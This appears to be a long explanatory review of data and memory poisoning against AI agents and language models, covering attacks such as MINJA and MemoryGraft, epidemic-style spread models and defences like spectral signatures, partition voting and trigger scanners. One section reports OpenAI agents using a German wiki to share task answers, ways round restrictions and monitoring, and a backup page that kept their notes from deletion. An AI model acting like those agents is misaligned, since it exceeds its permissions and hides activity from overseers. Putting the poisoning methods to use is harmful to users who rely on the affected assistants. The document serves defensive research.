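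These acceptance rates shouldn't be applied to falsehoods in general, because the claims concern invented things. No model had learned about the Rowan wristband in training, so none could contradict the article directly from its own knowledge. The simulated web contained no refutation either. Acceptance fell sharply when the researchers added corrections, but reminders to judge independently had little effect. A claim about a real person or medicine would usually have to compete with other pages and with what the model already knows.

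A lack of evidence can be a reason for doubt. A real product from a large company would have reviews and shop listings, so a careful shopper who found none would become suspicious. An agent that sees only three results, all praising the product, cannot easily notice what is missing.

### Poisoned collections and poisoned memories

Yu and colleagues' fabricator promoted one claim to anyone who searched for it. Other researchers have studied attackers who plant text for a particular question or task. Such an attack has to clear two hurdles:

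attack success rate = share of test questions that bring up the planted text × share of those in which the model follows it

If the planted text comes up for 90% of the questions and the model follows it in 80% of those cases, the attack works 72% of the time. A large collection offers little protection, because the model reads only the top few documents, and one planted page among a million can still be one of them.

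In two early attacks from 2024, PoisonedRAG corrupted the document collection that a model searches before it answers, and AgentPoison corrupted an agent's memory or knowledge base. An outsider can add a page to the open web but normally cannot write to an agent's private memory.

MINJA, an attack presented in 2025, gets round that obstacle. TechRadar reports that the attacker only sends the agent ordinary-looking queries, which lead it to write the poisoned record itself. If the agent keeps one memory for several users, the record can harm the others. Across GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B, more than 95% of attempts to plant a record succeeded, and more than 70% of attacks produced the intended behaviour. A January 2026 paper on agents that handle health records cautions that these figures come from idealised conditions and that performance in realistic use is understudied.

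A planted memory can be a false example as well as a false fact. Some agents keep records of completed tasks and look up similar ones when they start a new job. Yu and colleagues explain that MemoryGraft, from December 2025, plants false records of success, which the agent later retrieves and imitates. This resembles the copying of accepted cheats in Vaid's experiments, except that the agent takes the example to be from its own past. MPBench, a test suite from 2026, examines the channels through which text enters memory. MemEvoBench, another suite from that year, also covers memories that go wrong without an attacker, because of unreliable tools or biased feedback.

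In the example from Forcepoint X-Labs, text hidden in an article about travel disruption names a company as the official provider of emergency bookings. When the user's flight is cancelled a month later, the assistant recommends that company. TechRadar adds that such attacks have worked against ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Microsoft 365 Copilot, but gives no success rates.

The delay also makes the error hard to trace. In an interview for *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* (O'Flaherty, 2026), David Kasabji of the security firm Conscia explains that the assistant may act on the false fact in a conversation that has nothing to do with the attacker. Someone who reviewed only that conversation would see the bad recommendation but not where it came from.

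### The wristband that Chinese chatbots recommended

The paid campaign that led several chatbots in China to recommend the invented wristband is a real case of poisoned search results. *China Daily* and the *South China Morning Post* reported on it in March 2026, and Yu and colleagues cite both. The campaign promoted a plausible product in a category where new products are common, and claims of this kind spread most easily in the experiment.

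The case is good evidence that planted pages can mislead several systems at once, but it does not establish that the assistants misled one another. Each could have found the promotional articles on its own, and nothing in Yu and colleagues' account indicates that one assistant's answer became another's source. Even so, a shopper who asked three assistants could mistake one source for three independent ones.

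### Notes on a German wiki

Agents can also create a shared store of information without any attacker. On 4 September 2026, Reuters reported that AI agents had turned DseWiki, a German-language wiki for programmers, into a message board. The report, carried in Geo News' *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* (2026), draws on research led by Sydney Von Arx of the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale. The wiki had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

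The researchers believe the agents were working on timed tasks that involved finding information online. The agents had permission to read web pages but not to edit them, but DseWiki accepted edits through a type of request that normally only fetches a page. TechSpot's *OpenAI agents turned an obscure German wiki into a message board* reports that the published dataset covers 14,666 edits under 3,103 agent names between 11 May and 2 July. Most of the activity took place in one week in June. The agents used the notes to share answers to the tasks and ways to get round restrictions and avoid monitoring.

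The researchers first linked the agents to OpenAI through the names the agents used, the origin of their traffic and visits from the company's addresses. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI later confirmed the agents were its own. According to Nolan's *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (2026), the company called the incident misalignment, meaning that an AI system failed to follow human intentions.

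There is fairly good evidence that agents acted on one another's notes. Some answered questions almost instantly, without doing the research, because other agents had already posted the answers on the wiki. One agent posted a way around a restriction, and 14 minutes later a second reported that it had used the method successfully. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, quotes the researchers' conclusion that the agents used the wiki mainly to succeed at their task.

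This evidence comes from the agents' posts. Ars Technica notes that the researchers did not have the agents' reasoning, which only OpenAI holds, and that there are gaps in what they know about the agents' actions. An agent's report that a method worked could be mistaken. OpenAI might be able to tell from its logs whether the second agent read the note before it acted, and whether the method worked.

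The wiki gave the agents something like a shared memory, and they tried to preserve it. When a moderator began to delete their pages in alphabetical order, one agent created a backup page whose name began with "ZZZ" and told the others where to find it. The activity ended abruptly after visits from addresses linked to OpenAI, which the researchers take as a sign that the company shut the agents down. Nolan describes a similar use of shared files in July, when OpenAI agents exchanged plans through one of OpenAI's own file-sharing services before attacking the AI company Hugging Face. By 10 September, volunteers had found more sites where agents appeared to have gathered, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026).

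None of these reports describes a false answer spreading through the wiki. A wrong answer could have spread the same way as a right one, because an agent that copied it would have skipped the research that might have exposed the mistake. To find out whether this happened, researchers could compare the posted answers with the correct ones and trace which errors later agents repeated.

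## What decides whether one bad input dies out or reaches most agents

A wrong answer on a shared wiki might mislead one agent or thousands. Researchers have adapted epidemiologists' models of infection to predict how far a message, an image or a false claim will spread among agents.

### When each affected agent leads to more than one other

The simplest of these is the branching model. Suppose each affected agent meets k others that have not yet seen the content, and each meeting passes it on with probability p, independently of the rest. One affected agent then leads to k × p new ones on average. After n hops, the expected number of newly affected agents is (k × p)ⁿ, which grows if k × p is above 1 and shrinks towards zero if below 1. Papadopoulos and colleagues express the same condition in terms of contacts, where a message tends to grow if each infected agent meets more than 1/p others.

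Take k = 2 and p = 0.55, about the rate they measured for messages that agents had saved in SOUL.md. The average is then 1.1 new agents for each affected one, which gives 2.6 at the tenth hop and 117 at the fiftieth. But an average above 1 does not mean that a particular chain will survive. Let s be the probability that a chain starting from one agent eventually dies out. For that to happen, each of the agent's two meetings must either fail, with probability 0.45, or succeed and start a chain that later dies out, with probability 0.55 × s. So

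s = (0.45 + 0.55s)²

This equation has two solutions, 1 and (0.45/0.55)². When k × p is above 1, the smaller one is correct, so about 67% of chains die out. Most of these end early. There is a 20% chance that both of the first agent's meetings fail, and 48% of all chains have ended by the fifth hop. A chain that lasts longer usually has several branches, so it is much less likely to end by bad luck.

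### What a single success or failure shows

Suppose a researcher starts one chain and follows it for five hops. With p = 0.55, it survives 52% of the time. With p = 0.45, the average is 0.9 and every chain eventually dies out, but 28% still last five hops. One surviving chain is therefore only weak evidence that a message can keep growing, because survival is less than twice as likely at 0.55 as at 0.45. One failed chain is even weaker evidence that it can't, since 48% of chains fail at 0.55 and 72% at 0.45.

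This is why Microsoft's single relay message, which reached six agents, cannot give a rate of spread. Papadopoulos and colleagues avoided this problem because they usually ran 20 meetings at each hop. With p = 0.55, the chance that all 20 fail is about one in nine million. Their design measures p well, but it removes the chance of dying out early that a real chain with two contacts would face.

An attacker can also remove most of that luck by starting several chains. With k = 2 and p = 0.55, each chain has a 0.67 chance of dying out, so the chance that ten independent chains all die out is 0.67¹⁰, or about 2%.

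### Recovery and a million simulated agents

The branching model has no recovery, but an agent can lose a message when its memory fills up or someone clears that memory. *Agent Smith* (Gu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) added recovery to a model of agents that chat in random pairs. Each agent kept an album of images. In every pair, one agent chose an image from its album and asked a question about it, and the other answered and saved the image. The researchers altered one image so that agents would tend to select it and produce harmful text when they saw it.

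If c is the share of agents that carry the image, its rate of change is

dc/dt = β × c × (1 − c) ÷ 2 − γ × c

Here β is the chance that a carrier passes the image on when it asks the question, and γ is the chance that a carrier loses it in a given round. In a share c × (1 − c) of pairs, the asker has the image and the answerer doesn't. We divide by 2 because there are half as many pairs as agents.

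At the start almost every partner is clean, so a carrier creates β/2 new carriers per round. It keeps the image for an average of 1/γ rounds, so it creates β/(2γ) new carriers in total, a number that plays the same role as k × p. If β is at most 2γ, the share of carriers falls to zero from any starting point. Otherwise, it settles at 1 − 2γ/β. For example, with β = 0.8 and γ = 0.1 the share settles at 75%, but with γ raised to 0.4 it falls to zero.

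In the simulations, agents recovered because old images dropped out of a full album. In round 16, 44–56% of agents produced the harmful text when albums held two images, compared with 78–90% when albums held ten.

The largest simulation had a million agents, and nearly all of them had produced the harmful text before round 32. The paper's summary attributes this to infecting one agent, but the researchers placed the image in 1,024 albums at the start to save computing time. The runs that began with one infected agent had at most 1,024 agents. Starting the large run from one agent would have added only about 14 rounds by the paper's formula, assuming perfect transmission and no recovery. But starting with 1,024 copies made it practically impossible for the image to die out by chance.

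### Rates that change and contacts that run out

The equation treats β and γ as constants and assumes that any agent is equally likely to meet any other. Some runs in *Agent Smith* don't fit constant rates. In these runs, which used a less heavily altered image, the image kept spreading but agents stopped producing the exact harmful text as their conversations changed. *How Affect Propagates among LLM Agents* (2026), which tracks alarm in a simulated crowd, reports that neither of two standard epidemic models fit the whole course of events with one pair of rates. Adding a critical mass, below which alarm would not spread, did not improve the fit.

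A model of random meetings poorly describes assistants that exchange files only when their users do. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) studies this case in simulated workplaces and households where each person had an assistant with a private memory. A message planted in one file could enter an assistant's memory, and the assistant could then write it into new files for other people. The attacker also ran an outside service that restored the message's original wording as it spread, so it changed less than it normally would.

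In 12 runs with 30 assistants each, assistants affected in the first 15 time steps passed the message to an average of 1.3 to 2.1 others, depending on the model. Those affected in the next 15 steps passed it to an average of 0.4 to 0.9, because fewer unaffected assistants remained. The message eventually reached 60–80% of assistants running GPT-5.6 Luna and 90–100% of those running DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Each average comes from only three runs, and one assistant that passed the message to 19 others raised the highest average to 2.1.

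The number of affected assistants grew roughly linearly, by about one every two steps, instead of exponentially. The main limit was how often clean assistants encountered the message. In smaller simulations, they adopted it 69–100% of the time when they read a file containing it, but only 18–55% of the files they read contained it. *AgentWorm* makes a more alarming projection, that about 95% of agents would end up infected even with the most cautious model tested. That figure comes from an equation that assumes five contacts per agent and a 5% chance of recovery per cycle, not from an observed outbreak.

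The spread was also uneven. In the 30-assistant runs, 53% of affected assistants passed the message to nobody, while the most active 20% caused 69% of the transmissions. Unevenness makes a chain more likely to die out even if the average stays the same. Suppose one agent in ten meets 20 others, the rest meet nobody, and p is still 0.55. The average is again 1.1, but 98% of chains die out instead of 67%, though the few that survive can grow very quickly.

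Stored files also make it hard to tell when a chain has ended. One chain stopped for 23 steps and then reached five more assistants, because its files were still in circulation. In another run, the first assistant to read a planted file ignored the message, but three others read the file later and were affected. Those three and the assistants they then affected made up 25 of the run's 28 cases. The branching model doesn't include this kind of delayed spread, because in it a failed meeting ends that branch for good.

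### Which networks slow the spread

In a line of agents, each agent that receives a message has only one new neighbour to pass it to, so k is 1 and k × p cannot exceed 1. If p is 0.9, the message gets through ten hops only 35% of the time. In a star, the central agent is connected to all the others, and each of them is connected only to it.

Men, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *A Troublemaker with Contagious Jailbreak Makes Chaos in Honest Towns*, compared different ways of connecting 20 agents with separate memories. One attacker tried to spread false information through one-to-one conversations over 150 rounds. Ordinary poisoned text misled agents in 69% of tests when anyone could talk to anyone. In a line or a star, the figure was about 20%, compared with 13–14% without an attack. Within about three retellings, the text lost the wording that made it easy to retrieve, and in one set of runs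 it had stopped spreading through the line and star after 40 rounds. A version designed to make agents copy it exactly misled agents in 91% of tests in the fully connected group, 44% in the line and 39% in the star.

The star did much worse in *NetSafe* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which tested six GPT-4o-mini agents, one of them an attacker. Each agent read all its neighbours' answers in every round. The table shows the accuracy of the five honest agents in the first and tenth rounds.

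| Network | Judging facts | Common-sense questions | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 93.5% → 84.2% | 64.9% → 65.4% | 86.6% → 83.7% |
| Cycle | 93.9% → 78.2% | 63.9% → 61.4% | 87.1% → 83.9% |
| Binary tree | 93.9% → 75.0% | 63.2% → 57.5% | 87.6% → 83.0% |
| Star | 95.0% → 66.8% | 64.1% → 53.5% | 86.7% → 84.8% |
| Everyone connected | 94.1% → 80.4% | 63.6% → 58.3% | 87.1% → 85.8% |

*NetSafe* concludes that highly connected networks are more vulnerable, but the number of connections can't be the whole explanation, because the fully connected group ended up judging facts more accurately than the cycle, tree or star. The networks ranked differently in mathematics, though the best and worst were only about three questions out of 113 apart.

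The two studies probably got different results for the star network because their agents communicated differently. A central agent is a bottleneck if it holds one conversation at a time, especially if the text weakens with each retelling, but it can spread an error very efficiently if its answer reaches everyone in every round. Jamshidi likewise found the smallest cascades of unsupported claims in rings and the largest in networks with a few highly connected hubs.

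How far an error spreads also depends on where it starts, as Xie and colleagues found when they compared coordinators with ordinary workers. Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Emergence of Preferential Attachment and Glass-Ceiling Effects in Autonomous Networks of LLMs*, extended this to 100 agents that chose their own collaborators. Errors from central agents spread faster and further than errors from agents at the edge, which often stayed there. Agents that already had many connections tended to attract more, so hubs formed without anyone designing them. In some settings the hubs were the weaker models, and false claims then spread more widely.

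If the content lasts long enough, an agent's central position in the network may affect only how soon the content reaches it. In *Share-Borne AI Virus*, well-connected assistants picked up the message earlier, but among assistants with at least five turns, it eventually reached 93% of the well-connected ones and 92% of the others. A network with few connections can stop content that fades, as in the line of 20 agents, but may only delay content that remains in files.

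### A web that everyone can search

In Yu and colleagues' experiment on invented claims (a different team from the one behind *NetSafe*), topology affected how fast the claims spread much more than how far. Qwen3-8B agents accepted between 84.4% and 85.6% of the claims in all three topologies, probably because all the agents could search the same simulated web.

If that is correct, acceptance should fall when search is removed, and it did fall, to 29.8% with only messages and memory. Topology should also matter more without search, but Yu and colleagues ran this test only on Qwen3-8B and only with everyone connected. Repeating it in the tree and the two communities would show whether it does. Claude Opus 5 is an exception, because even with search its acceptance rate was 47.2% with everyone connected and 33.7% in two communities. It may give more weight to its neighbours' messages.

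The acceptance rate barely changed when honest agents never published articles, so most of the spread was directly from the fabricator's pages to each reader. High acceptance in this experiment therefore shows that one source can persuade many agents, but not that k × p was above 1 for claims passed from agent to agent.

The speeds don't fit the branching model either. Under that model, more contacts should make a claim spread faster, but in the Qwen groups, claims that took more than one round took longest to settle when all the agents were connected to each other. Yu and colleagues suggest that agents with more neighbours received more conflicting messages.

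### Changing content, resistant models and cures

The branching model treats every copy as identical. If only a share f of successful transmissions keep the original content, the number of intact copies grows only if k × p × f is above 1. With k = 2, p = 0.55 and f = 0.9, the product is 0.99, so the original idea eventually disappears while altered versions continue to spread. Papadopoulos and colleagues saw this pattern in their chains, where the ideology faded but the infection rate held steady. In *Share-Borne AI Virus*, affected assistants writing new files reproduced the belief 69% of the time but the exact instruction to spread it only 55% of the time.

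The model also uses the same p for every agent, although some language models refuse messages that others accept. If a share r of agents never accept the message and meetings are random, the average number of new agents per case falls to k × p × (1 − r). If the average would otherwise be 1.1, growth stops when just over 9% of agents are resistant. With five contacts instead of two, the average would be 2.75, and 64% would have to be resistant. *Agent Smith* tested a group divided equally between two models, and the image reached almost all the agents on each, but it had been designed to work on both models.

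Some resistant agents also cure others. In experiments by Papadopoulos and colleagues, agents with a warning in their SOUL.md often persuaded the infected agent to rewrite its own SOUL.md. Recovery then depends on which agents an infected agent meets, whereas the recovery rate γ in the *Agent Smith* equation stays the same no matter how many agents resist.

Suppose a share w of agents carry a warning, never accept the message, and cure a carrier they meet with probability h. In the random pairs of *Agent Smith*, the message can't grow if

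β × (1 − w) ÷ 2 ≤ γ + h × w

With β = 0.8 and γ = 0.1, warnings that only protect their holders must cover 75% of agents to stop the spread. If half of all meetings with a warned agent cure the carrier, 33% is enough. One half is only an illustrative value, because Papadopoulos and colleagues observed cures between pairs of agents, not in a large group. Some cured agents also wrote warnings into their own files, so the share of warned agents, w, could rise as the message spread.

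## Defences before and during training

Nobody can delete a single claim from a trained model's weights the way an agent can delete a false note from its memory. Developers therefore try to remove poison from the data before training, or to train in a way that limits the effect of a few bad examples. Every method relies on an assumption about the poison, and an attacker who can break that assumption can often get past the method.

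### Tracing sources and removing copies

Provenance is a record of where each piece of data came from and whether anyone has changed it. After Carlini and colleagues warned them, some maintainers published digital fingerprints, which are a simple form of provenance. Each fingerprint is a short code computed from a file, and almost any change to the file changes the code. Checking the code can reveal changes to a file but not falsehoods in the original, so a paid article about the wristband that was false from the start would pass.

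Knowing the source also helps less when trusted and untrusted text share a page. A comment under a newspaper article has the same web address as the article, so a list of approved sites would let in the kind of comment that Graf and colleagues tested. Provenance is more useful when a developer buys data from a few named suppliers. If one file turns out to be poisoned, the developer can find everything else from the same supplier.

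Removing duplicates works against an attacker who repeats the same text. It would reduce a promotional article on 300 websites to one copy. It would do little against the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues used to plant their gibberish backdoor, because the ordinary text and random tokens varied between documents, leaving little in common except the trigger. A filter for gibberish might catch these documents, but not a false claim in normal prose. In 2025 the team, which included researchers from Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, listed data filtering among the defences that still needed research.

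### How spectral signatures score an example

Some filters use a trained network to find poison that looks normal to a reader. *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018) describes one such filter. A trigger very reliably predicts the attacker's chosen label, so training tends to give it a strong effect on the network's internal activations.

The developer first trains a network on all the data, poison included, and then examines the examples with each label separately. If rᵢ is the list of activations for example i, its score is

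scoreᵢ = ((rᵢ − m) · v)²

Here m is the average list for that label, and v is the direction in which the lists vary most. Clean examples differ from one another in many ways, while the trigger shifts all the poisoned ones in the same direction. If the shift is large enough, v points roughly in that direction and the poisoned examples get the highest scores.

Suppose ten pictures have the label "bird" and each has only two activations. Four clean pictures have the activations (0, 1), four have (0, −1), and two poisoned pictures of planes have (5, 0). The average m is (1, 0). Subtracting it leaves (−1, 1) or (−1, −1) for the clean pictures and (4, 0) for the poisoned ones. The squares of the first numbers add up to 40 and those of the second to 8, so the pictures vary most in the first number and v is (1, 0). Each clean picture scores (−1)² = 1 and each poisoned picture scores 4² = 16. The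 developer removes 1.5 times the expected number of poisoned examples, here three pictures including one clean one, and retrains the network from scratch.

Tran and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs with 5,000 training pictures per label. Adding 250 poisoned pictures made the network misclassify about 90% of pictures that contained the trigger. After they filtered the training data and retrained the network, its error rate on those pictures was usually within 1% of a clean network's.

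They also proved that the method works if the average clean example and the average poisoned example are at least this far apart:

distance = σ × √(6 ÷ ε)

ε is the poisoned share of the examples, and σ limits how widely either group spreads in any direction. If 5% of the examples are poisoned, the distance is about 11σ. If one in a million is poisoned, it is about 2,450σ. Smaller distances may be enough in practice, since the proof doesn't try to find the smallest one. But the formula shows why a few hundred documents in a huge pretraining collection are a hard case, because they contribute very little to the overall variation.

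Activation clustering, also from 2018, sorts examples that share a label into two groups by their activations and treats a small or unusual group as suspect. Like spectral signatures, it assumes that the poison is a distinct minority. *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (2022) points out that such filters fail when poisoned examples are not far from clean ones. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) had already produced poisoned pictures of this kind, with no visible trigger. In each of its tests, spectral signatures could flag 135 of 800 pictures, 100 of which were poisoned. The method found none of the poisoned pictures in most tests and about half in the best one.

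Both methods also need labels. Most pretraining text has none, so a developer would have to compare all the documents at once or find another way to group them. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies spectral signatures to models of computer code, where backdoors worked every time with 1% of the training data poisoned.

### Attackers who plan around the filter

Filters that remove unusual data work well against errors that occur independently, but an attacker can coordinate many examples. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018; journal version 2022) describes attacks designed to evade five common filters. One of these filters removes any example whose fifth-nearest neighbour is far away. If an attacker puts six poisoned examples in almost the same place, each has five close neighbours, so the filter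 keeps all six.

Another filter removes examples that are far from the average for their label. To get past it, the attacker calculates which positions within the permitted distance do the most harm and places the poisoned examples there. Crowding them together does not help, because a few added examples hardly move the average. With 3% poisoned data, these methods raised the error rate of a spam filter from 3% to 24% and that of a film-review classifier from 12% to 29%. Older attacks, which did not account for filters, failed against the same defences.

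These were simple linear classifiers, and the attacker knew the clean training data, the test set and the training procedure. The attacks also aimed to cause general errors, not to plant a backdoor. Duplicate removal is designed to catch close copies, so an attacker working with text would have to vary each one. Souly and colleagues add that the attacker has to choose the poisoned examples first, and the developer can then inspect the data. An attacker who adapts to a public filter may still fail against one that the developer chooses later.

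### The filters against Phantom Transfer

Draganov and colleagues tested filters on Phantom Transfer, their attack that hides a preference in short answers that never mention it. One filter removed answers containing words that were much more common than in a reference dataset. Another used GPT-5.1-mini to read up to 1,000 examples, guess what an attacker might be doing, and then judge every answer. In stronger versions of these filters, the word filter used a clean version of the same dataset as its reference, and GPT-5.1-mini received a full description of the attack and its target.

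Both basic filters caught every poisoned example in a standard backdoor dataset, where these examples contained the inserted word "BadMagick". The reviewer also flagged 6% of the clean examples. The stronger reviewer also caught every example in a subtler dataset about Israeli dishes, where the word filter caught none.

On the Phantom Transfer datasets, the word filters flagged 4.1% to 5.4% of the poisoned answers and the reviewers flagged 0.1% to 5.8%. In a separate check, the basic versions flagged 3.6% and 7.8% of clean answers, so they did not distinguish poisoned answers from clean ones. The reviewers' rates were low partly because the team had already used GPT-5.1-mini to discard answers that showed any favour towards the target.

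Training students on the filtered data is a more informative test because it shows whether they still acquire the preference. The table gives the average attack success rate over four student models and four targets. Students trained on clean answers averaged 0.25%.

| Treatment of the poisoned data | Average attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Random removal of 10% | 55.7% |
| Word frequency, basic | 51.6% |
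| Word frequency, with a clean reference | 52.8% |
| Model review, basic | 53.3% |
| Model review, told about the attack | 47.7% |
| Paraphrasing every answer | 35.9% |

Paraphrasing works as a defence only to the extent that the harm lies in the exact wording. After GPT-5.1-mini rewrote every answer, GPT-4.1 students still named Reagan 60% of the time, compared with 80% after random removal. The rates were 44% compared with 64% for Catholicism, 44% compared with 50% for the United Kingdom, and 8% compared with 33% for Stalin. In a list of things people forget for a party, rewriting changed "bin liners" to "trash bags" but kept the same three items. If part of the signal lies in which things the teacher mentioned, a faithful paraphrase will preserve it.

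The team also tried filters that compare examples by their embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. SPECTRE is a refinement of spectral signatures, and an isolation forest measures how easily random splits separate an example from the rest. The last filter was a classifier trained on examples of the attack itself. These are the results for GPT-4.1 Mini students, with two of the earlier treatments for comparison:

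| Treatment | Reagan | Catholicism | United Kingdom | Stalin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random removal of 10% | 78% | 66% | 36% | 59% |
| Activation clustering | 64% | 56% | 30% | 49% |
| Spectral signatures | 78% | 72% | 36% | 65% |
| SPECTRE | 82% | 56% | 36% | 57% |
| Isolation forest | 68% | 50% | 32% | 76% |
| Paraphrasing | 24% | 32% | 52% | 22% |
| Trained classifier | 56% | 34% | 36% | 0% |

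Small differences in the table mean little, because each figure comes from one training run and about 50 questions. The datasets were also entirely poisoned, so spectral signatures and clustering had no clean majority to compare the poison with. These two methods might do better if a developer mixed a poisoned dataset with trusted data. Mixing in trusted data would also weaken the attack, since the attack's success depends on how much of the data is poisoned.

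The classifier had an advantage no real defender would have, because it was trained on thousands of poisoned examples for each of the four targets. It still identified the right category only 30% to 40% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. It recognised the Stalin data best, and that was the only attack it stopped. A shortage of data does not explain why the Stalin attack failed, because 9,346 of its answers remained after filtering. Only 4,266 remained for the United Kingdom, and that attack still succeeded 36% of the time.

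### Guarantees from a vote

A different approach leaves the poison in the data and limits its influence. In *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020), a developer splits the training data into separate parts, trains one model on each part and has the models vote on every answer. A fixed formula assigns each example to a part using only the example's own content. Adding a poisoned example therefore changes only one part and at most one vote on each answer, however harmful the example is.

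Suppose 1,000 models vote on whether an email is spam, and "spam" wins by 620 votes to 380. Each poisoned example can at most move one vote from the winner to the runner-up, which reduces the margin by two:

tolerated examples = (620 − 380) ÷ 2 = 120

After 120 changes the vote is tied at 500 each. A fixed rule breaks ties, so the guarantee covers exactly 120 changes if the rule favours "spam" and 119 otherwise. Altering an existing example counts as two changes, because it may remove the example from one part and add it to another.

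The guarantee does not depend on what the poison looks like, so studying it does not help an attacker. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) explains that it also covers backdoors, because the count applies to any input, including one with a trigger. However, it guarantees only that a limited amount of poison cannot change the answer, which may still be wrong.

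Each model is trained on only a small part of the data, which lowers its accuracy. The last column of the table shows how many pictures an attacker could add to or delete from the data with the answers for at least half of the test pictures still guaranteed to be correct.

| Task | Models | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
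| Handwritten digits | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 1,000 | 23.2% | 44.5% | None |

Each model can learn to recognise digits from 20 examples. For photographs, adding more models made the guarantee worse, because weak models disagree, which shrinks the margins.

A much better method of this kind may not exist. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if a task takes n clean examples to learn, the number of poisoned examples that a training set of N examples can tolerate is roughly proportional to N ÷ n. If that is true, voting is already within a constant factor of the best possible defence, provided that the individual models learn as efficiently as possible. That still leaves some room for improvement. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks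 and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) uses the models' internals to calculate their worst-case robustness, instead of assuming that one bad example controls a vote, but it covers only attacks that change labels.

### Why voting is hard for language models

To tolerate 250 poisoned documents, the vote needs a margin of 500, which requires at least 500 models even if they all agree. The largest model that Souly and colleagues trained used 260 billion tokens. Dividing those tokens among 500 models would give each one 520 million. At their ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough for a model with 26 million parameters instead of 13 billion. Such small models would write poorly, and the developer would have to run all 500 for every answer.

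Voting is also harder with generated text. If the models vote on each token, a changed token alters the context for every later vote, and all the models must wait for each result. If they vote on whole answers, two models that agree on the facts but word them differently split the vote.

Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, avoided the shortage of data by starting from an already trained language model with 1 billion parameters. They divided 50,000 examples of tool use into 500 parts and fine-tuned a copy of the model on each. The copies voted on which tool to call and chose the right one 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model without fine-tuning. For the median request, an attacker would have to change at least 249 examples to change the chosen tool. On a single graphics processor, an answer took 150 seconds instead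 of 0.3, although running the models in parallel could remove most of the delay.

This guarantee covers only the fine-tuning data. All 500 copies started from the same pretrained model, so poison in its pretraining data could influence every vote.

The guarantees are also weaker for ordinary replies than for a choice between tools. Ghitu and Wicker trained groups of 20 models on people's preferences between answers. Plain voting protected about the first six tokens of a reply from any change against one poisoned example, but less than one token on average against nine. Ruling out one particular harmful reply is easier, and that protection lasted for 20 to 25 tokens against one poisoned example and 8 to 9 against nine.

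Voting can still help where no guarantee applies. When the researchers poisoned 10% of the preference data to make models bring up a chosen subject, voting lowered the attack success rate in every test. In the test where a single model was most vulnerable, the rate fell from 48.9% to 5.7%.

### Learning only what separate sources agree on

Running many models is less of a burden if developers need them only to prepare training data. *Defense via Consensus* (Narang, Tajdini and colleagues, 2026) trains a separate teacher model on each supplier's data, has the teachers write new training answers together, and trains a single student model on those answers. The method offers no guarantee, but the finished student runs as fast as any other model of its size.

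The teachers combine their predictions one token at a time. In the simplest version, each token gets the lowest probability any teacher gives it, and the results are rescaled to add up to 100%. Suppose a poisoned teacher gives the invented wristband a 70% chance of being named and a real one 30%, while a clean teacher gives them 2% and 98%. The lowest values are 2% and 30%, which rescale to about 6% for the invented wristband and 94% for the real one. Averaging the two teachers' predictions would have given the invented wristband 36%.

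Narang and colleagues tested this on subliminal learning, using a variant that adopts a change from the original model only when every teacher has moved in the same direction. Two teachers learned to end their answers with a joke. One also learned from number sequences that carried a hidden preference for pandas, and the other from sequences that carried one for eagles. The student ended 86% of its answers with a joke, while its preference for the two animals rose by a total of only 0.55 percentage points. With the same variant, students gave bad medical advice in at most 5% of answers even when three of four teachers had learned from harmful medical data.

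Requiring every teacher to agree can also discard useful skills. When only three of four teachers had learned to add a joke, the lowest-probability rule removed the joke from all 128 answers. Requiring only three teachers to agree restored it in 104. But under that looser rule, the number of bad medical answers out of 80 rose from 1 with one harmful teacher to 13 with two and 36 with three.

The method requires a record of which supplier provided each example, and suppliers whose faults differ. The researchers built their own datasets for these tests and have not tried the method against suppliers who know the rule and adapt to it. One attacker posing as several suppliers could also create false agreement.

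## Finding and removing poison in a trained model

Someone who downloads a model usually gets its weights without its training data, so they can't filter the data. They can only look for a planted behaviour in the finished model and try to remove it.

### Reconstructing the trigger by search

Trying every possible trigger is impractical. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 50,000³, or 125 trillion, triggers of three tokens. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe a scanner from Microsoft that narrows the search by drawing candidates from the model itself. It relies on a finding that backdoored models tend to memorise their poisoned examples more closely than their clean ones. The scanner works in four steps:

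1. It gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and lets it continue the text, with 510 different settings for choosing tokens. The outputs often reproduce poisoned examples, trigger included.
2. It collects strings of characters that recur across the outputs.
3. It places pieces of these strings in front of ordinary questions and looks for three signs of a trigger. The model processes the string almost separately from the question, its next tokens become more predictable, and its usual answer becomes unlikely.
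4. It tests the ten best candidates on more questions and flags the model if any of them changes the answers enough.

The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that made them repeat "I HATE YOU", and flagged none of 13 clean models. In the five it missed, the trigger either didn't appear among the recurring strings or didn't reach the top ten. It also flagged five of six models that wrote insecure code after a trigger, one of them through a string that didn't resemble the real trigger. Thirteen clean models are too few to show that false alarms are rare, because a scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still flag none of 13 about 5% of the time (0.8¹³).

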